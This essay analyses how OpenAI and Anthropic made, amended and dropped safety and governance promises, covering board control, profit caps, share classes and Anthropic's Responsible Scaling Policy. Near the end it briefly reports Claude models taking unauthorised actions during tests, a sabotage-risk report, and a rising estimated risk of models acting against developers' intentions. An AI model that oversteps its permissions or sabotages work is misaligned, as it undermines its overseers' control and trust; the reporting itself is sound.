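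In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

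Few companies have promised to give up so much. OpenAI would have had to stop competing when it had the most to gain, and concern for its reputation would have given it little reason to keep its word. A company that built AGI first might no longer need anyone's trust, so OpenAI would have had to keep its promise in what could be the last round of the trust game.

OpenAI also kept the right to decide whether the promise applied, because it would have judged whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to success. It could sincerely disagree with a rival that considered itself careful, much as Credit Suisse and its American bankers disagreed about what the bank's bonus policy had been.

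Euronews (2026) reported that the promise is missing from the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This is at least a coherent reason not to hand everything to one leading project. But OpenAI could drop the promise without the consent of anyone who had relied on it.

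### A limit on profits

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit's board controlled, and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

The cap was supposed to weaken the temptation to put profit before safety, but it did so only for very large profits. An investor who expected to earn ten or fifty times the original stake had as much to gain from a rushed product as an investor in any other company. OpenAI could also change the cap, and The Economist reported that it had altered the terms so that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling in under four years.

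A board oversaw all this, and its legal duty was to the charity's mission. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on its members.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

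Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman was back by the following Wednesday, and three of those four directors left the board.

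The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

But the charity controlled a company whose value depended mainly on staff who could quit. Suppose OpenAI was worth 100 to the charity with its staff and 5 without them. By insisting on the dismissal, the directors risked leaving the charity with 5. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, and since Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, they could have continued much of their work there. Oil refineries made good hostages partly because, unlike staff, they could not leave for a competitor.

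The directors also seem to have lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the report on costly signals that discussed Anthropic's delay in launching Claude. Altman had complained to her that it criticised OpenAI.

A better-prepared board might have won. If the directors had published detailed reasons and lined up a respected successor, some employees might have sided with them. Still, anyone who now joins such a board and the chief executive both know that the staff and investors of a successful company can defeat the board. Both would therefore use a lower value for a in the formula above.

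### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised that, over the next four years, this work would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date. Computing power is an AI developer's scarcest resource, so this looked like a serious commitment.

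The words "to date" made OpenAI's pledge smaller than it sounded, because they excluded computing capacity added later. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in mid-2023, the pledge covered 20. If capacity then tripled every year, it would reach 2,700 units after three years, and the pledged 20 would be less than 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI also did not publish its total capacity or the team's share, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping even this smaller promise.

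Their information came from people inside. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune soon reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

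This could easily have taken longer to come out. That same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the practice. When only employees can see a breach, such an agreement reduces q almost to zero.

Breaking the promise freed scarce chips for products that customers were waiting for, but OpenAI suffered some bad press and lost some researchers. The non-profit's board, which Altman had rejoined by then, had the power to insist on the pledge but did not publicly do so.

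### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would give up control of the business. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and some had made part of their money conditional on a change. But the charity's assets belonged to its mission, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, have the job of protecting charitable assets. After months of talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The two officials allowed a revised plan to go ahead in October 2025, on conditions that included these:

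- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require the company to hold back a model.
- The chair of that committee sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
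- The company must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are firmer than anything in the Charter because a public official with legal powers can object if OpenAI departs from them. Their weakness is that the foundation relied on much the same people to run the business and to check it. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was also a director of the company.

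The restructuring also abolished the profit cap. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The table illustrates the difference this makes, using an invented figure of $500 billion for the total that everyone other than the foundation could have received under the old caps. It leaves out the right to more shares.

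| Value of the company | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is a moderate success, but much worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The new terms also give the foundation, which oversees the company, a stake in ordinary profits. Its directors do not receive the money themselves, but the size of its grants now rises and falls with the share price. If the foundation stopped an important product and the shares fell by a third, it would lose tens of billions of dollars.

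Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave the money. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its word. Musk also runs a competing AI company, which made him an odd person to defend the charity's mission. Most people who might care about the mission had given OpenAI nothing and had no claim to bring. In November 2026 OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation, the legal form it had adopted in the restructuring.

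### What a public benefit corporation owes outsiders

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

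Being a public benefit corporation gives a company's directors a defence against shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

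When Anthropic described its governance, it explained that being a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders for doing so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, and at a listed company they must together own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so a wealthy critic, or a few dozen moderately wealthy ones together, could have gained the right to sue by buying about 24,000.

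They would probably lose. A director who is informed and has no personal interest in a decision meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. If Anthropic released a model that its own staff thought risky, its directors could argue that staying ahead of less careful rivals also benefits humanity, and a judge would be unlikely to call that irrational. A user or a neighbour of a data centre who owns no shares cannot bring the case at all. The company has to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but the law does not require an outside body to check the report. (False statements in a prospectus are a different matter, because investors can sue over them.)

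Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the spectacles seller Warby Parker, are much smaller and offer little guidance. Gadinis makes a similar point in his own article. Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", according to the summary of Gadinis (2026) in *Berkeley Law professor*.

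### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main mechanism for handing over control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose only real use is to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how it would elect a growing number of directors, starting with one of five and ending with a majority.

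In October 2026, the trust had four members and one empty seat, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms.

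The trustees don't need Anthropic's money, and the trust's terms limit their financial stake in the company's results. But they are less well placed to notice a problem, because most have demanding jobs elsewhere and they presumably know about Anthropic's models mostly what Anthropic tells them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

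Anthropic must notify the trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a sale of most of its shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood shortly before the share sale. The trustees could then ask their chosen directors to object, but they cannot give orders themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

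The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. Under the rules that loops describes, it could elect four of the seven directors. One of its four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and in early October his seat was still empty. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For about five months the trust could have restored its majority by choosing one person. The delay may have had a good reason, since a suitable candidate must be free of conflicts of interest and willing to serve, but it does not suggest that the trust expected to need its votes soon.

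### One share for seven founders

For the share sale, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. The table follows the prospectus, with some details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
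| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders a majority in every general vote, including elections of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more shares to the public cannot dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

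The founders would keep this power even with a small stake in the company. At the time of the filing, each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they owned roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with 50.1 per cent of the general votes and about 2 per cent of the shares. The pledge reduces what each founder would personally gain by putting profit first, though at the offer price each would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80 per cent.

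The prospectus states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors, but according to Ortutay, the trust elects only three of the seven directors alone. The other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

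Founders can sit on that committee because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors choose its board, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report by Reuters journalists. So the trust's control of the board legally allows a founder to help decide whom the trust may appoint.

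Suppose the trustees conclude that the chief executive has broken a safety promise and want the board to replace him. They can count on at most three votes, from the directors they can dismiss and replace. The three directors the founders elect will probably support him, so the result depends on a seventh director who was acceptable to both sides. That director might well be independent, since neither side can easily remove someone the other wants to keep. But under the earlier certificate the trust could fill four seats without asking this committee, so on paper the share sale appears to have weakened the trust. An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trust's choices.

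### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's critics have worried since 2023 that someone could abolish it. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, as the lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. An experiment like this might need a failsafe in case the trustees turn out to be foolish or corrupt.

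But shareholders could also use the failsafe to escape the trust's control. The failsafe's value to outsiders depends on the exact majority required and on who counts towards it, and Anthropic kept these details private. Four days before the prospectus appeared, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, described the trust as opaque and noted that its rules remained undisclosed. loops found that converting the Class T shares into ordinary ones required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way for shareholders to bypass the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

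The share sale changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Outside investors could not do it alone. The employees would vote through their Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few protected matters but not on ordinary business.

Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its mission, and they know far more about its models than any trustee does. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI the employees overturned a disinterested board's decision. If Anthropic's trustees clashed with a popular chief executive, employees would have the deciding vote, and both loyalty and money would give them reason to side with him.

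Abandoning the public benefit purpose would be harder. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose a change to a company's certificate before shareholders can vote on it, so the founders could not make the change with their 50.1 per cent alone. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who does not care about the mission would acquire the trust's share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. They would keep their wide discretion in deciding what that purpose required.

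### Founders or investors

Critics of the arrangement object that the founders are the people the trust was supposed to check. The founders run the company, hold most of the general votes, and are likely to have a veto over the director who could decide a close vote. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point, because it cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

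The reply is that investors are the greater danger. Anthropic began preparing the extra votes in the summer of 2026 to help protect the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Without the extra votes, a fund that disliked an expensive safety measure could campaign to replace the directors whom the trust does not elect. Investors bought about $81 billion worth of ordinary shares even though, according to the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, holders of those shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

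Special voting shares are common among technology companies and do not seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class did slightly worse. Strong companies may be better able to demand such terms, so the figures do not prove that founder control helps. They also measure returns to shareholders, not how founders use their control. A founder who is free to ignore shareholders can use that freedom for a safety programme or for any other purpose.

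Which side is right depends mainly on who wants to break the promise. If shareholders press for quick profits and the founders want to resist, the Class F share lets them. The Lincoln family's holding may have protected the bonus in Cleveland in a similar way. But if the founders change their own minds, the same share protects them from nearly everyone who might object. They might do so even without greed, because they sincerely believe that a promise they made is now helping a more reckless competitor.

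Competitors put pressure on both founders and shareholders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Founders who believe that have their own strong reason to continue when their published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would require them to stop.

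The balance of power is due to shift when the founders leave. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the trust will have the most power on the board, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. A hostile investor would then need at least two elections to replace a majority, even if the trust did not exist. The founders have thus promised outsiders a more independent Anthropic later, but they will largely decide when that happens.

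## A published promise to pause: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and for more than two years the policy included a promise to stop if safety fell behind. It was the first safety framework, a published policy in which an AI developer sets out the safeguards that different model capabilities call for. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

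Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet. In 2023 its models did little more than chat, but later ones might act on their own or help people make weapons. In the post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone produce a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. These included filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy.

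In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Part of this promise was easy to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they can't see whether the model has passed one of the policy's thresholds, because Anthropic ran or arranged the tests.

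Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. For the most dangerous models, it promised to wait for the safeguards at ASL-4 and above, which it left largely undefined and hoped to specify once it knew more about those models.

The first version also had an exception for rivals' conduct, but only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and more AI would help to prevent it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI posed, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate AI.

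This made the exception much easier to use. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of reaching a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. Under the first version, that would have mattered only if the rival was also reckless enough to threaten imminent catastrophe. But the new clause was in a footnote, and many people still thought the pause was unconditional.

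### Amendments before the rewrite

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The company now had to argue that the model was still far enough from the threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. This was a sensible change because fixed tests can miss dangers nobody anticipated, but an outsider can check a test score more easily than an argument. The usual interval between full assessments also grew from three months to six.

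Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of the policy's versions that it did not always follow the letter of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. In some other tests it left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the results could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, and it was surely right about the three days, at least. It disclosed these lapses itself, unlike most of the companies that missed their climate targets, but it also responded to the late tests by allowing itself more time.

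In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That month it also issued version 2.2 of the policy, which widened the group of company insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. The change was small, but it shows how a company can meet a standard partly by adjusting it.

By early 2026 the policy's thresholds were becoming hard to apply. One of them covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

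### What version 3.0 changed

The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old promises into those the company will carry out whatever its rivals do and those it only recommends to the whole industry. For instance, the company will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to resist hackers working for a government is now a recommendation that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

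| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | The same | No general commitment to pause |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Exception in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic promises the strongest safeguards only if rivals have them or it has a clear lead |
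| How Anthropic judges a threshold | Mainly by tests fixed in advance | By arguing that the model is far enough away | By an assessment in a regular published report |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that could greatly speed up research. It must then wait until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it is well ahead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that its own risk is contained. Anthropic must then match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic considered likely enough to rewrite its policy for.

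Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals' were weak, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals' are strong. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. In that case, the old policy would have required Anthropic to keep its strong safeguards, while the new one allows it to go ahead with weaker ones.

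In return, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it will grade itself on. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about.

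The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies are creating similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism, but not confidential information.

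### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It thought that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became very dangerous, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. A report by RAND, a research organisation, calls the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

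Anthropic had also expected the thresholds to be clearer. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

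This ambiguity is dangerous when reaching a threshold triggers something expensive. According to Williams and Freund, one argument for the new version was that a company facing a costly pause has an incentive not to declare that it has reached the threshold. Suppose a pause would cost the company 100, and the evidence is so unclear that outsiders have only a one in ten chance of showing that the model has passed the threshold. By the keeping condition, the company must stand to lose at least 1,000 if outsiders show this, or it will be tempted to decide that the model falls just short. If passing the threshold only requires an outside review that costs 5, a potential loss of 50 is enough. The company is then more likely to report honestly, but its report leads only to a review instead of a pause.

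Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He had never thought the policy's influence depended on a binding promise. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that governments will find it easier to require a safeguard if many developers adopt it or agree that it is important. This can work even if each developer is free to change its mind. He also thought companies knew too little about future models to choose binding rules wisely.

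Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, saw the voluntary stage as a useful trial. He thought precise if-then rules had turned out to work badly in some ways, and that it was better to learn this from a company's policy than from a law that would have been hard to repeal. This is probably the best argument for letting a company revise its promises, at least while nobody knows which rules work, though it is less reassuring to people who had understood the policy as a guarantee.

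### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. They worried that without the pledge, Anthropic would be more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable sign of danger, and could have moved governments to act when a report would not. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest admission to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the pledge in place and then used the exception for rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

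They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also welcomed the honesty but argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He did not think Anthropic should pause purely because it had once said it would, but he thought a company that is right to abandon a promise can still owe something for having made it.

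Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and its board could do so at any time, so the dispute is partly about what the company's employees told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls them telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him up and ordered them not to release him, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. After the rewrite, a board member described the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

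Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic of the first version by writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Thomas thought that critics had taken this remark out of context, but he conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He counted himself among those who had shown poor judgement.

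Thomas also revealed that early discussion of something like version 3.0 had been widely accessible to staff since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. He did not think the company had ever decided that the commitments were soft. In his account, it had never settled what "commitment" meant in a document it expected to amend. He may well be right, and the situation resembles the misunderstanding over bonuses at CS First Boston, where two readings of a promise coexisted until events brought them into conflict. Unlike CS First Boston, Anthropic had critics who kept asking which reading was correct.

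### What a rewritable promise is worth

The keeping condition, g ≤ q × L, does not account for a company that can amend its promise. Such a company can rewrite the promise first and then do as it likes. If it would lose R by rewriting, it keeps the promise only if g is no greater than q × L and no greater than R. Suppose that a company would lose 30 by pausing, 50 by openly breaking its promise, and only 10 by rewriting the policy, and that outsiders are certain to notice an open breach. The company rewrites the policy. Even with a harsher penalty for a breach, it would keep the original promise only if pausing meant losing 10 or less.

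R should not necessarily be as large as possible. Suppose that a pause sometimes prevents harm worth 100 to the public, and sometimes prevents nothing because rivals carry on. The company loses 30 by pausing either way. If it would lose 40 by rewriting its policy, it pauses in both cases, and if it would lose 10, it pauses in neither. No value of R makes it pause only when pausing does some good, because it has the same incentive not to pause in both cases. For that, someone outside the company would have to judge its reasons for rewriting the policy and make rewriting easy only when they are good.

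Anthropic's policy gives nobody outside the company the power to block changes to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

There is little sign that rewriting the policy hurt Anthropic's business. In June 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, put the company's value at $965 billion, and its share sale followed in November. No regulator could punish Anthropic for changing a voluntary document. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, but Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal duties.

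Anthropic may have kept some of the benefits of its promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, suggested that the company had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He rejected the claim about regulation because he thought the commitments were supposed to make binding if-then laws more likely by showing that such commitments worked. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic was like the companies that kept their better ratings after missing an emissions target.

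The damage was mainly a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Some of them had heard in earlier years that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then saw it do so. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka, wrote that the scaling policy had been the next reason to trust the company, and that this reason was now gone too. Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy contained only statements of intent, and asked Anthropic's employees to stop using the word "committed".

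It is harder to tell whether staff left Anthropic because of the rewrite. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in autumn 2026. Some of them argued that Anthropic was pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. The dropped pledge probably made these critics less patient with the company, but they had other complaints.

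One reader replied to Mowshowitz that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. The reader had a point, because if breaking a promise hurts a company more than never making one, a cautious company will make none, and outsiders will have even less to hold it to.

### The first nine months

Anthropic amended the new policy three times by the end of May. In version 3.1 it clarified that a model reaches the research threshold if AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not if it merely doubles researchers' productivity. It also stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 mattered more to outsiders because it gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological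 weapons.

It also achieved two of its roadmap goals by April. It launched ambitious research projects on security and wrote an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These are real tasks, but a company that chooses its own goals can choose ones within reach, and launching a research project is much easier than stopping a government from stealing a model.

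Anthropic held models back during these months, though the policy no longer required it to. In April it announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting around cybersecurity defences, then released a version in June. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training after some Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests that summer. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning.

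In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also disclosed a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Its old policy did not require it to publish regular reports of this kind.

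On the research threshold, however, the public learned less than Anthropic knew. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2 overall.

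### Evaluators inside the company

The difference became known because Anthropic had let outsiders read the private version. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

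METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On these figures, AI alone would have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.8, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. The comparison is rough because the policy uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.8 and the threshold.

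In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

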